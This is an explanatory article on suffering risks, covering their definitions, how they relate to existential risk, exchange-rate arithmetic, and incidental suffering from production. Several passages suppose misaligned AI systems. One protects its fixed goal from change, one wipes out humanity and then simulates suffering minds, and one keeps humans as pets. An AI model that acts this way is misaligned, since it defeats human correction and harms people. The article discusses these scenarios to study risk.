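# Suffering risks (s-risks): what counts as one, and the incidental, agential and natural ways they could arise

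## The idea of an s-risk and the terms it needs

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond anything in Earth's history. The idea belongs mostly to moral philosophy and the study of humanity's long-term future. Writers still disagree about how much suffering a risk must involve to count as an s-risk.

Max Daniel, then at the Foundational Research Institute (now the Center on Long-Term Risk), explained the idea in 2017 with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*. His talk, *S-risks*, starts with Greta, a human mind copied into a small computer. Matt's job is to persuade such copies to run their owners' smart homes. When Greta refuses, he speeds up time for her, so that she endures many months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds.

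Although the story is horrible, Daniel says it is not an s-risk, because Greta is one prisoner and he reserves the term for severe suffering on a cosmic scale. To illustrate an s-risk, he asks his audience to imagine the same confinement on a scale many orders of magnitude larger, for instance with a vast population of copied minds going through it.

### Where the term came from

The long version of the name goes back to Brian Tomasik, an American essayist who later co-founded the Foundational Research Institute. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), he argued that space colonisation would more likely add to total suffering than reduce it, even with humans in control. Space colonisation here means the settlement of other planets and star systems by humans, their descendants or machines.

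The short names "suffering risks" and "s-risks" appear in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor. They credit Tomasik with having essentially coined the term. At the time, people concerned with the far future talked about "existential risk", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase for extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Because that phrase covers both a future full of misery and a future with nobody in it, Althaus and Gloor wanted a separate term for futures full of misery.

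Tomasik's essay dates from 2011, though some of the arguments now in it may be later. According to its header, he first wrote it in December 2011, made major updates in 2012 and 2013, and last revised it in July 2019. Althaus and Gloor cite it as a work of 2013, while Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography has one entry dated April 2015 and another dated August 2023.

Daniel's talk followed in 2017. Baumann (2018) divided s-risks by cause in *A typology of s-risks*, which he updated in 2022, and most later writers use this division. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (2023) brings together the scattered arguments and covers the moral case, the possible causes and the proposed remedies. The term also appears in academic journals. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) weighs s-risks against extinction and against "personal disasters"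 such as serious illness, and asks when it is acceptable to expose people to risks they never agreed to.

All of these works come from the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Center for Reducing Suffering, or an author with ties to one of them. Both organisations exist largely to prevent this kind of outcome. That doesn't make the arguments wrong, but most people who have studied s-risks already thought them important, and there is less outside criticism than there would be in an older field.

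### Sentience, digital minds, lock-in and expected suffering

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. A dog is sentient because it feels pain when it treads on a thorn, while a smoke alarm responds to smoke without feeling anything. Only sentient beings can suffer, so an estimate of how much suffering there could be naturally starts with a count of sentient beings. Even now, humans are a small part of that count. Baumann points out that wild animals make up the vast majority of sentient beings on Earth.

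A digital mind is a computer program that is, or might be, sentient. Nobody knows whether a program could suffer. Daniel thinks that most current views in the philosophy of mind allow it in principle, whereas DiGiovanni ties the possibility to "some theories of consciousness" and calls the position controversial. Digital minds feature prominently in this literature because software is easy to copy. A mind stored as a file could be duplicated as easily as a photograph on a phone.

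Such files need not take up much room. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimated that storing the connections in a human brain would take about 100 terabytes. They calculated that one gram of a hypothetical diamond, storing one bit per atom by using two kinds of carbon atom for 0 and 1, could hold this data for the population of Britain. Running the minds, rather than just storing them, would also take energy and processors.

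Lock-in is a state of the world, such as a set of ruling values, that nobody can undo for a very long time. A mild example is the standard keyboard layout, which dates from the age of mechanical typewriters and is still used because everybody has already learnt it. A world government that could never fall would be a much stronger example. DiGiovanni discusses two ways something like this could happen. An AI agent with a fixed goal has a reason to protect that goal from change, since a later version of itself with a different goal would stop pursuing the current one. And once settlements are many light years apart, their inhabitants would find it hard to agree on a change of course.

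Lock-in also matters because it could answer a common objection to planning for the far future, that nobody can foresee the effects of an action over millions of years. DiGiovanni argues that such foresight may be unnecessary. Suppose the world could soon settle into either of two lasting states, one much more prone to s-risks, and people alive now can make the safer one more likely. They then need to predict only how their actions affect which state the world enters, because that state will persist. He grants that it may be very hard to tell which state is safer, and that the world might drift into the worse one gradually anyway.

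Expected suffering is the sum of the suffering in each possible future, weighted by that future's probability. Insurers calculate expected losses in the same way. If a house has a one in a thousand chance of burning down this year, and the loss would be £300,000, the expected loss is £300, even though almost every owner will lose nothing.

Weighting outcomes this way can make a rare one account for most of the expected total. Suppose a typical future contains one unit of suffering, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a future with a million units. The unlikely future contributes a thousand units to the expected total, and the typical one contributes about one. Althaus and Gloor similarly think that most of the expected happiness in the future comes from a few unlikely scenarios with enormous amounts of it, so the average future looks better than the median one. But these calculations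 depend heavily on small probabilities, which nobody can measure.

### How many beings the future could hold

The main reason to expect far more sentient beings in the future is the amount of unused space and energy. Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and the Sun is one of about 250 billion stars in the Milky Way.

Armstrong and Sandberg worked out how far a determined civilisation could spread. They used "exploratory engineering", which means designing with machines that known physics permits but that nobody can yet build. Their analysis depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that people will eventually be able to do whatever nature already does, including making things that copy themselves and things that think. The second is that machines will be able to take over any task that anyone can perform.

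Given those assumptions, automated equipment takes Mercury apart to build solar collectors. The work speeds up as each batch of collectors powers the next, and the whole planet is gone in a little over 31 years. The collectors orbit the Sun and power a launch system, which fires probes directly at every galaxy within reach, without stops at stars along the way. Each probe carries a 30-gram payload that can build copies of itself. On arrival, the probe brakes with a rocket, lands on an asteroid or planet and repeats the process, sending copies to the stars of the new galaxy.

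How far the probes get depends on their speed, which depends on what kind of rocket can stop them at their destination.

| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Braking rocket | Farthest reach, in today's distances | Galaxies within reach | Collection time needed to power all launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nuclear fission | about 4 billion light years | 116 million | about 30 minutes |
| 80% | Nuclear fusion | about 7.6 billion light years | 762 million | 6 hours |
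| 99% | Antimatter | about 13.3 billion light years | 4.13 billion | about 2.3 hours |

The collection times assume that the collectors turn a third of the Sun's output into useful power. The distance is limited because the expansion of the universe carries far-off galaxies away too quickly for anything launched today to catch them. The cosmology paper *A Map of the Universe* explains that astronomers can see many galaxies that no signal or rocket from Earth will ever reach.

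There are reasons to doubt these numbers. The six-hour figure assumes a tiny payload. With a 500-ton payload, the size of a cautious design from 1980, the same launches would use between about 900 and 11,400 years of collected sunlight, which Armstrong and Sandberg still regard as trivial on a cosmic timescale. They admit that the fission rocket is the weakest part of their design, because they assume it is 90% efficient. They also do not predict that anyone will colonise the universe in this way. The astronomer David Kipping, whose newer model is discussed in Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), leaves out specific machinery and treats expansion as a growing sphere, because he thinks guesses about advanced technology tend to age badly.

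A deeper doubt led Armstrong and Sandberg to write the paper. If spreading between galaxies is this easy, another civilisation should have done it already, but there is no sign that any has. One explanation is that intelligent life almost never gets started, which would leave humanity's prospects unchanged. Another is that civilisations tend to destroy themselves before they spread, in which case the huge future populations, and the s-risks that depend on them, would never exist. The galaxy counts are therefore an upper limit on how far life from Earth could spread under generous assumptions, and they are not evidence that it will spread at all.

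Still, the ceiling is so high that a tiny fraction of it would be enough. If each of the 116 million galaxies within reach of the slowest probes has as many stars as the Milky Way, together they contain about 3 × 10¹⁹ stars. If one star in a million supported a population the size of present-day humanity, there would be roughly 29 trillion times as many people as there are now. The one in a million is arbitrary, but the result fits the loose claim by Liu and Writer, in a video script on s-risks, that future beings could outnumber today's by trillions to one. Digital minds could push the number higher, since they would not need a habitable planet.

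### Why colonisation multiplies suffering along with everything else

Tomasik notes that living things on a planet's surface use a tiny share of the energy their star radiates. A civilisation that captured much more of it could run many orders of magnitude more intelligent computation than biology does now. He concludes that total suffering would increase unless almost none of that computation involved suffering.

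More minds would not necessarily mean more suffering, because a richer and wiser civilisation might also be kinder. But if the average being suffered a thousandth as much as now and the population had grown a trillionfold, total suffering would still be a billion times what it is today. For the total to fall, average suffering would have to shrink by a larger factor than the population grew. That could happen if the people in charge cared enough and noticed every kind of being that can suffer, but expanding into space would not by itself bring it about.

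History gives some reason for worry. DiGiovanni compares space settlement with the Industrial Revolution, which greatly sped up economic growth but also led to factory farming. The number of land animals killed for meat rose from at least 10 billion a year in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020. Growth on that scale required only the ability to breed more animals, not cruelty from the people who ate the meat. Knutsson accordingly treats the power to create new beings as a basic risk factor. If the number of beings were fixed, their lives could still be terrible and very long, but the total suffering would be small compared with what unlimited creation allows.

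None of this shows that a large future would be bad on balance, since colonisation would multiply happiness too, as Tomasik accepts is plausible. Althaus and Gloor even expect the future to contain more happiness than suffering, at least if extreme happiness and extreme suffering are given equal weight. They still worry because, if even a small share of an astronomically large future were bad, the amount of suffering would be astronomical.

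### Three ways it could happen

Baumann sorts s-risks by what causes the suffering. He offers his examples as informed guesses and warns that they might cover only a small fraction of the possibilities, just as a medieval scholar could hardly have foreseen the atomic bomb.

In an incidental s-risk, suffering is a by-product of pursuing some other goal, as on factory farms today, but on a far larger scale. In an agential s-risk, an agent deliberately causes suffering, either as an end in itself or to put pressure on someone else. In a natural s-risk, suffering occurs without any agent causing it, as when wild animals starve or fall ill, but across a vast number of worlds.

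## What counts as an s-risk, and how it differs from an extinction risk

Writers on s-risks agree that the suffering must be enormous, but some compare it with the suffering that has already occurred on Earth and others with the suffering they expect in the future. This choice determines which futures count, and it also affects whether an s-risk is a kind of existential risk or something separate.

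### How much suffering is enough

For Daniel, the suffering must be severe and must far exceed the total suffering on Earth so far, including every famine, war and illness in human history and every animal that starved or was killed by a predator. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, similarly write of severe suffering on an astronomical scale.

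In a footnote to his typology, Baumann instead requires the suffering to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, also uses current suffering as the baseline. Baumann does not use this baseline everywhere, since the definition Knutsson quotes from Baumann's 2022 book is nearly word for word Daniel's.

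The two tests can give different results. Suppose, for illustration, that animals have been suffering at today's rate for 500 million years. A future with a thousand times as much suffering as today would pass Baumann's test on its first day, but it would have to last 500,000 years before its total even equalled Earth's past suffering. The difference hardly matters for the largest futures, because a population trillions of times the present one would soon pass both tests. It matters for intermediate cases, such as a cruel regime that fills the solar system and collapses after a few centuries.

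Factory farming is not an s-risk by either Daniel's or Baumann's standard. Daniel considers it roughly as bad for the individual animal as an s-risk would be, since people commonly judge that it would be better not to bring a hen into existence if she will live in a battery cage, but he thinks it falls short on scale. Baumann agrees, and this follows almost by definition from his standard, because the suffering on today's farms is part of today's total suffering and so cannot exceed it.

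Head counts alone can mislead, because numbers that sound cosmic can be reached on Earth. Grey and Segerie mention "trillions of sentient beings" as a possible size for an s-risk. Today's farms slaughter about 70 billion land animals a year, or a trillion in roughly 14 years.

Althaus and Gloor instead define s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", by which they mean significant relative to expected future suffering. DiGiovanni adopts the same phrase. The Center on Long-Term Risk now puts Althaus and Gloor's definition at the top of its page for Daniel's talk, above a text that still contains the older one.

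The expected suffering in this definition includes only suffering that people can influence. Otherwise, the benchmark might include suffering in galaxies we can never reach, and there might be so much of it that no event we could influence would look significant. Baumann instead calls such suffering a "non-influenceable" s-risk, which he considers lamentable but not worth anyone's effort. He also admits that "risk" is an odd word for suffering that is already happening, but he keeps it for simplicity and takes the risk to be that people fail to reduce the suffering when they could.

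### Testing the relative definition

To illustrate their definition, Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. They call this an s-risk but not an existential risk. The unhappy beings number more than a quadrillion times the present human population, but there is only one for every ten billion happy beings, so humanity has kept almost all of its potential. They concede that the future would be better still if the unhappy beings were happy too.

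However, the example leaves out the figure their definition most depends on, which is how much suffering to expect in any case. Suppose the expected amount, averaged over all the ways the future might go, equals 10³⁰ such unhappy lives. The event would then equal a hundred-thousandth of expected suffering, which hardly anyone would call significant. If the expected amount were 10²⁴ lives, the event would be ten times that amount. The same event, with the same suffering, would therefore be an s-risk only in the second case.

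Althaus and Gloor's wording also leaves unclear whether an event's suffering should be multiplied by its probability before it is compared with the expected total. Suppose that total is still 10²⁴ lives, and an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening would bring ten times as much suffering. The event contributes only 10²² lives to the expected total, or about 1 per cent.

A later forum post, addressed to researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), uses both an absolute and a relative test. The suffering must be astronomical, for example more than Earth has seen so far, and it must also be significant compared with other sources of expected future suffering, where expected suffering is the amount multiplied by its probability. Under Althaus and Gloor's definition, an ordinary war might look significant if humanity were likely to die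 out soon, because expected future suffering might be so small. The absolute test rules this out. The relative test is meant to ensure that s-risks, provided people can do something about them, will always be a top priority for those who mainly want to reduce suffering in the long-term future.

| Definition | What the suffering is compared with | Does the definition say "severe"? | The 10²⁵ unhappy beings, if expected suffering is 10³⁰ such lives |
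|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel | All suffering on Earth so far | Yes | An s-risk, if their lives are bad enough |
| Baumann's typology | Suffering today | No | An s-risk |
| Althaus and Gloor | Expected future suffering that people can influence | No | Not an s-risk |
| The later forum post | Both Earth's past and expected future suffering | No | Not an s-risk |

A relative test is useful for deciding what to work on, but it makes "s-risks are a priority" partly true by definition. It also means that nobody can classify a single scenario without first forecasting all the others. Daniel's fixed benchmark, Earth's past suffering, avoids both problems, though nobody can measure that precisely either.

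The word "severe" excludes some futures that would qualify on total suffering alone. If small pains add up without limit, a galaxy full of people with mild headaches could contain more suffering than the whole of Earth's history, but Daniel would not call that an s-risk. Knutsson starts with a world as terrible as possible, full of torment and slaughter, where innocent victims beg for death. He also counts worlds where somewhat fewer beings suffer, or where they suffer less severely, as long as their condition is awful.

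### Total suffering, or outcomes worse than extinction

None of these definitions involves subtracting happiness from suffering. Knutsson says that a future with many horrible lives and many fortunate ones should count if the severe suffering is vast. People treat ordinary disasters the same way. They would call a famine in one province a disaster even if the rest of the country ate well.

Many people nevertheless use the term more narrowly. 80,000 Hours, which gives advice on high-impact careers, has come across various definitions and notes that people who talk about s-risks often mean outcomes worse than human extinction. The definition matters because 80,000 Hours thinks that the future will very likely contain some suffering, potentially on a very large scale, but that outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely.

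The wiki of the forum LessWrong has a separate term, "hyperexistential risk", for fates worse than death on an astronomical scale, and suggests that all s-risks arguably qualify. That is plausible if "fates worse than death" describes the victims, whose lives may well be worse than death, but it doesn't follow that the future as a whole is worse than an empty one. In Althaus and Gloor's example, only someone who thought that one unhappy life outweighed ten billion happy ones would prefer extinction.

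### Where s-risks sit on Bostrom's grid

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) places risks on a grid by scope (how many people are in danger) and intensity (how badly each of them would be affected). Later writers usually call intensity "severity". The grid leaves out a third dimension, probability.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
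| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Grey and Segerie reproduce a version from 2012 with more rows and columns. Its widest scope is "pan-generational", which covers humanity overall or almost all future generations. Its worst severity is "crushing", which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. Human extinction is both pan-generational and crushing.

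Daniel considers s-risks worse than extinction in both scope and severity. Their scope is wider because they threaten sentient life throughout the universe, not only future humans or their successors. They are more severe because they remove everything valuable and add something terrible. Similarly, for one person, a fatal car crash is dreadful, but a lifetime of torture with no chance of escape is arguably worse. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*, the term for this severity is "hellish".

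Daniel defines s-risks as having the largest possible scope and severity. He also says that they are roughly as severe as factory farming. A hen could be treated even worse than it is in a battery cage, but the two remarks are compatible if "largest possible severity" refers to the last column of an extended grid, for lives worse than never existing, rather than to the worst pain imaginable.

The grid fits s-risks less neatly than it fits extinction. Bostrom's examples concern people who already exist and could lose their money or their lives. Most victims of an s-risk would be beings who would otherwise never have lived, so they would have no earlier, better state to lose. To place them on the grid, one has to ask, as people do about battery hens, whether it would be better not to create such lives at all.

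### With or without extinction

Vast suffering might follow human extinction or happen while humanity survives, so placing s-risks "beyond" extinction does not mean that they always include it. LessWrong gives an example of each combination, and every example involves a misaligned AGI, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's and goals that conflict with human ones.

An s-risk could cause vast suffering without human extinction. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a perpetual totalitarian dictatorship that develops the technology to settle space. LessWrong suggests an AI that fills the universe with severe suffering, but this example is less clear because it is hard to see where humans would live.

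| | Humanity dies out | Humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| Vast suffering | An AI wipes out humans, then simulates many suffering alien civilisations | A perpetual dictatorship settles space and its subjects suffer indefinitely |
| No vast suffering | An AI wipes out humans and creates no suffering minds | An AI keeps humans as pets, limiting their growth without causing them immense suffering |

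People most easily overlook the case in which an AI ends humanity and then creates suffering, because they tend not to consider what could happen after extinction. 80,000 Hours notes that such an AI could keep developing technology, which could cause animals or digital minds to suffer. "Extinction" can mean the end of humanity or, more broadly, the end of intelligent life that originated on Earth. This AI would cause the first but arguably not the second, because it would itself be intelligent life from Earth.

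An AI that keeps humans as pets causes an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, even though humanity survives, because it permanently deprives humans of nearly everything they might have achieved. Humanity also survives without vast suffering in good futures, but LessWrong's classification omits them because it covers only existential risks.

### Whether s-risks are a kind of existential risk

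LessWrong counts s-risks as existential risks under Bostrom's original definition, on the grounds that they threaten to permanently and drastically curtail the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life. Grey and Segerie call them a special class of existential risks. Daniel's talk is subtitled "Why they are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them".

Althaus and Gloor had separated the two ideas a year before that talk, and the talk's published text has included a qualification since June 2019. The qualification describes a universe that is one quarter filled with suffering and three quarters with happiness. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could regard this universe as humanity's full potential. On that view, an s-risk would have occurred without an existential catastrophe.

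Althaus and Gloor's example with 10²⁵ and 10³⁵ beings makes the point better than the universe that is one-quarter suffering and three-quarters happiness, because the loss in their example is a tiny fraction of the total when suffering and happiness have equal weight. If a universe full of happiness counts as 1, the mixed universe scores 0.75 minus 0.25, or 0.5, at equal weights. Humanity has then missed half of what it could have had, which many people would call a drastic loss. If each unit of suffering cancels three units of happiness, the mixed universe scores zero, no better than an empty one.

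Most of this dispute is about the word "potential". If humanity fulfils its potential only by avoiding all suffering on a vast scale, every s-risk caused by humans or their machines is also an existential risk. If humanity can fulfil its potential by achieving most of the value available, some of these s-risks are not existential risks, and the number depends on how much weight suffering gets.

Two further kinds of case count against the claim that s-risks are always existential risks. Bostrom's definition of an existential risk requires a permanent loss, but none of the definitions of an s-risk requires the suffering to last for ever. A government might create and torment an astronomical number of digital minds, and its successors might then end the practice and build a splendid civilisation. And if wild animals suffered on a vast number of distant planets, that would be an s-risk in Baumann's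 sense, but it would not harm humanity's prospects. It therefore seems safer to treat s-risks and existential risks as overlapping categories.

### Why work on one can make the other worse

Reducing extinction risk can make an s-risk more likely by making humanity more likely to survive. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20 per cent chance that humanity dies out early and, if it survives, a 1 per cent chance of an s-risk. The overall chance of an s-risk is 80 per cent of 1 per cent, or 0.8 per cent. Halving the extinction risk raises the chance of survival to 90 per cent and the overall chance of an s-risk to 0.9 per cent, even though the chance of an s-risk if humanity survives is still 1 per cent. This calculation leaves out s-risks that follow human extinction.

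Daniel gives disaster shelters and protection against deadly pandemics as real examples. Both may prevent extinction, but to a first approximation neither changes how the future goes if humanity survives. Althaus and Gloor think shelters might even make the future worse, if the people who rebuilt civilisation had worse values and more dangerous arms races than people today.

Daniel also gives an example of the reverse. If engineers could guarantee that a superintelligent AI would shut down after a thousand years, this would do little to prevent extinction, since the AI would have plenty of time to kill everyone first. But it would prevent any s-risk that depended on the AI running longer than that.

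Some work reduces both extinction risks and s-risks. Althaus and Gloor expect greater global stability to make human survival more likely and to improve the futures in which humanity survives. Some AI safety research could also reduce both risks, for example by stopping an AI that would kill everyone and then create suffering minds.

Althaus and Gloor compare reducing extinction risk to buying tickets in a lottery over possible futures. A tiny portion of the tickets bring something close to utopia, others bring a great deal of happiness mixed with serious suffering, and some bring suffering on an unprecedented scale. People who care most about suffering have more reason to reduce the number of terrible tickets than to buy more tickets.

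### When survival is good in expectation

Whether the lottery is worth entering depends on an exchange rate, the number of units of happiness that a moral view requires to outweigh one unit of suffering. Write H for the expected happiness in a future where humanity survives, S for the expected suffering, and r for the exchange rate. The value of survival is then

H − r × S

If extinction counts as zero, survival is good in expectation only when this number is positive, that is, when H/S is greater than r.

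Suppose H is 100 and S is 1, a ratio of 100. Survival is worth 100 − 10 = 90 for someone with an exchange rate of 10, and 100 − 1,000 = −900 for someone with an exchange rate of 1,000. These two people can agree on every forecast about the future and still disagree about whether humanity's survival is good.

They will also have different priorities. For example, if the chance of survival is again 80 per cent, one project might raise it to 90 per cent, while another might halve the suffering in futures where humanity survives.

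| | Exchange rate of 10 | Exchange rate of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of survival | +90 | −900 |
| Gain from raising the chance of survival from 80% to 90% | +9 | −90 |
| Gain from halving the suffering if humanity survives | +4 | +400 |

Both people want less suffering and disagree only about the project that makes survival more likely. With an exchange rate of 10, that project is better if the two cost the same, but worse if it costs three times as much as the other.

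A ratio of 100 between expected happiness and expected suffering could describe a pleasant world with occasional misfortunes, but it is also compatible with a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Suppose nine futures in ten contain 100 units of happiness and no suffering, and the tenth contains 9 units of suffering and no happiness. Expected happiness is 90 and expected suffering is 0.9, so the ratio is 100. If one unit of suffering counts as much as 1,000 units of happiness, survival would be bad in expectation even though it would probably turn out very well.

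The ratio is meaningless until its units are defined. Althaus and Gloor use an equal-weight scale, on which they expect the ratio to be above one, perhaps well above. They report that some prominent figures in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, had privately estimated it at a million to one. At that ratio, survival would be good even with an exchange rate of 1,000. Althaus and Gloor think the estimate is far too high because it makes too little allowance for mistakes and unforeseen causes of suffering.

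Setting extinction at zero is also a simplification. It leaves out the deaths and fear that extinction would involve, the wild animals that would live on, and whatever an AI might do after humanity was gone. If any of these involves a lot of suffering, extinction is worth less than zero, and survival could be better than extinction even if its own value were negative.

### Suffering-focused ethics

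Very high exchange rates are typical of suffering-focused ethics, the family of moral views that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. Some people who hold these views would accept suffering in exchange for enough happiness. Others think no amount of happiness could make up for the worst suffering. On their view, the condition for survival to be good can't be met if such suffering is expected. Knutsson goes further and doubts that positive value exists at all.

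A common argument for views of this kind starts from the choice to have children. Many people think it would be wrong to create a child certain to live in agony, but not wrong to decline to create a happy one. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the Asymmetry. It suggests that preventing miserable lives matters more than adding happy ones, and an s-risk consists largely of miserable lives that somebody could have avoided creating.

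The main difficulty with these views is their implications at the extremes. If the exchange rate has no upper limit, a galaxy of contented people and one tormented child would be worse than a galaxy with nobody in it, which most people find hard to believe. Daniel acknowledges that many people consider a flourishing future more important than preventing the suffering in a mixed one, although the organisation he represented was committed to suffering-focused views.

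People can want to prevent s-risks without accepting a suffering-focused view. Even at an exchange rate of 1, halving the suffering in the example is an improvement. Whether someone holds such a view matters when money or effort spent on s-risks could have gone towards survival.

### Why a high exchange rate need not favour extinction

Althaus and Gloor, who take suffering-focused views seriously, give reasons why even people with an exchange rate of 1,000 and a forecast ratio of 100 should not welcome the end of humanity. These reasons concern relations with people who hold different values and doubts about one's own.

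Extinction is final, whereas a surviving humanity could think harder about ethics and change its plans, for instance by deciding not to settle space. The value of keeping such choices open is called option value. It gives people who lean towards a high exchange rate, but are not certain of it, a reason to support some efforts to preserve humanity. The strength of that reason depends on how likely later generations are to reach a better view and be able to act on it. It is weakest for the futures that people worried about s-risks fear most, such as a permanent dictatorship or an indifferent AI, because those able to change course would not want to.

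Moral uncertainty also raises the problem of how to combine views that disagree. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the right exchange rate is 10 and a 40 per cent chance that it is 1,000. Weighting the values of survival from the example by these probabilities gives 0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 900 = −306. The less likely view determines the sign of the result because its value is much further from zero, and the two views may not measure value on the same scale.

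Althaus and Gloor use another method, a "moral parliament", in which each view gets votes in proportion to how credible it seems. If the more hopeful delegates had 60 votes against 40, they could not be outvoted on survival, but they would have good reason to offer the others a large budget for reducing s-risks. Althaus and Gloor conclude that suffering reduction deserves many votes and significant resources. The method prevents a view that someone only half believes from deciding everything, but it does not show that survival is good.

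Even people who have no doubts about their own values have reason to cooperate, because much of their effort would cancel out if those who hope for a great future worked against those who fear a terrible one. Althaus and Gloor want people worried about s-risks to complement work on survival by addressing what could go wrong afterwards. Sotala and Gloor likewise describe preventing s-risks as a goal common to many value systems.

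The forum post for alignment researchers suggests that people who want a vast and happy future should, in turn, take reasonable precautions against causing an s-risk by accident. It compares them to parents who want many children, who should take reasonable precautions so that none of them ends up predictably unhappy. Both sides can accept this bargain while still disagreeing about the value of the future, provided each can expect the other to keep to it.

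### Knutsson's case for limits on extinction prevention

Knutsson reaches a demanding conclusion about extinction without using an exchange rate. He draws on the ethics of risk, which studies when it is acceptable to expose others to danger. He argues that exposing someone to a risk is harder to justify if the harm could be extreme, if the person has not consented, or if someone else would benefit, especially if the beneficiary also makes the decision. It is harder still if the benefit is "pure", meaning that it does not reduce anything bad.

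He illustrates the last point with a driver who hurries to hospital with a badly injured passenger. The speed puts pedestrians at slightly greater risk, but it could spare the passenger a lifetime of chronic pain, and most people would approve. The same driving would be indefensible if its only purpose were to intensify someone's pleasure.

Settling space to create happy lives shares the features that make the second drive wrong. The possible harm is extreme and could happen on an unprecedented scale, future beings cannot consent, and the benefit is pure if creating happy lives relieves no existing hardship.

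Knutsson rejects the possible reply that future people would be getting a good bet, with a large chance of happiness and a small chance of misery. On Knutsson's view, no individual would face such a bet, because the good and bad futures would be so different that different beings would exist in each. Those who suffered in the bad future would never have had a chance of the happy lives.

He then separates the reasons extinction might be bad. He calls the deaths and suffering of people alive at the time "personal disasters", to be treated like those in any other mass death. In his view, ten billion deaths are worse than ten million because there are more of them, but extinction adds no separate moral concern. He does not regard the absence of future happy lives as bad, and compares it to a lifeless planet, which nobody needs to rescue. Some people also value the human species or its culture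 for its own sake. He doubts that such things have value apart from individuals, and argues that even if they do, that value must be weighed against the risk of extreme suffering.

He concludes that people should generally limit measures against extinction to those that also reduce the risk of severe suffering on a large scale, or at least do not increase it. He also notices a problem of motive. If people try to save humanity partly for their own benefit, and thereby expose later generations to terrible risks, they make the decision and benefit from it while others bear the danger.

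Parenthood is a hard case for this argument, because a child cannot consent to being born and every life carries some risk of extreme suffering. Knutsson could reply that a child at least gets the good parts of its own life, unlike the victims in his two futures. But he also observes that not creating someone is an exceptionally effective way to spare them disasters, so the comparison may trouble him less than most readers. His argument also depends heavily on his view that a missing happy life is no loss. Someone who sees the end of all future happiness as a tragedy will accept greater risks to avoid it.

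It is also unclear how much his rule would permit. A vaccine against a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone prevents billions of personal disasters. On the figures used earlier, it also raises the overall chance of an s-risk, because more possible futures contain people. Knutsson prefers measures such as preventing great wars, which could make survival both more likely and less dangerous. A measure that halves the extinction risk from 20 to 10 per cent would leave the overall chance of an s-risk unchanged if it also cut the chance in surviving futures from 1 per cent to about 0.89 per cent, a fairly modest improvement.

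## Incidental suffering: by-products of production and simulation

An incidental s-risk arises when an agent pursues a very large goal, such as running an economy across many star systems, in the most efficient way even though this causes suffering. The agent could be a company, a government or an AI system. According to Baumann, the agent may not care about the suffering, or it may prefer a painless method in theory but refuse in practice to use the extra resources that method requires.

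Daniel finds incidental suffering more plausible than deliberate harm because it doesn't require cruelty. In his talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he says it is very unlikely that anyone will build an AI whose ultimate goal is to create suffering, and he thinks evil intent accounts for only a tiny part of what people should worry about.

### When the harmful method is cheaper

The agent will use the harmful method when

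saving > weight × suffering

The saving is how much more a painless method would cost. The suffering is the amount the harmful method causes, and the weight is the most the agent would pay to prevent one unit of it.

Suppose an agent can staff a mine for £1,000,000 with digital workers that suffer, or for £1,050,000 with workers that don't. Choosing the workers that suffer saves £50,000 and causes 100,000 units of suffering in total.

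| Agent | Weight per unit of suffering | Most it would pay to prevent the suffering | Workers it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | £0 | £0 | Suffering |
| Mildly concerned | 10p | £10,000 | Suffering |
| More concerned | £1 | £100,000 | Painless |

The mildly concerned agent would rather avoid the suffering, but it does the same thing as the indifferent agent. It would switch to painless workers if they cost less than £10,000 extra, whereas the indifferent agent would pay nothing extra.

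A bigger project doesn't change these choices if costs and suffering grow in proportion. With a trillion mines, the mildly concerned agent would be willing to pay a trillion times as much to prevent the suffering, but it would also save a trillion times as much by allowing it.

The result is different if the main expense is inventing the painless worker. Suppose the invention costs £1 billion, after which painless workers cost no more than other workers. The mildly concerned agent wouldn't pay that for one mine, but it would pay up to £10 billion for a million mines, so it would fund the invention. DiGiovanni makes the related point that an s-risk from the labour of digital minds is unlikely by default if it is very easy to design minds that suffer little or not at all. If it is hard, some agents may not have enough reason to make the effort.

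An agent that cares a great deal about suffering can still cause as much of it as one that cares very little, if it underestimates the suffering it causes. Suppose the more concerned agent thinks there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that its workers feel anything. It will then pay at most £100 to protect them, so it will still choose the workers that suffer.

Competition makes it harder for companies to act on concern about suffering. Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, quotes Agarwal and Edelman's warning that more effective technologies tend to displace less effective ones in business, even when they have serious ethical flaws. A company that pays for workers that can't feel pain may lose its customers to a competitor that doesn't.

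### Factory farms, slavery and laboratories

Factory farming is the clearest precedent. Baumann points out that the most efficient way to meet demand for cheap animal products happens to make the animals miserable. About 70 billion land animals were killed in 2020, or roughly nine for every person alive. Most buyers would probably prefer the animals not to suffer, but they save a little money and either give the suffering little weight or don't think about it.

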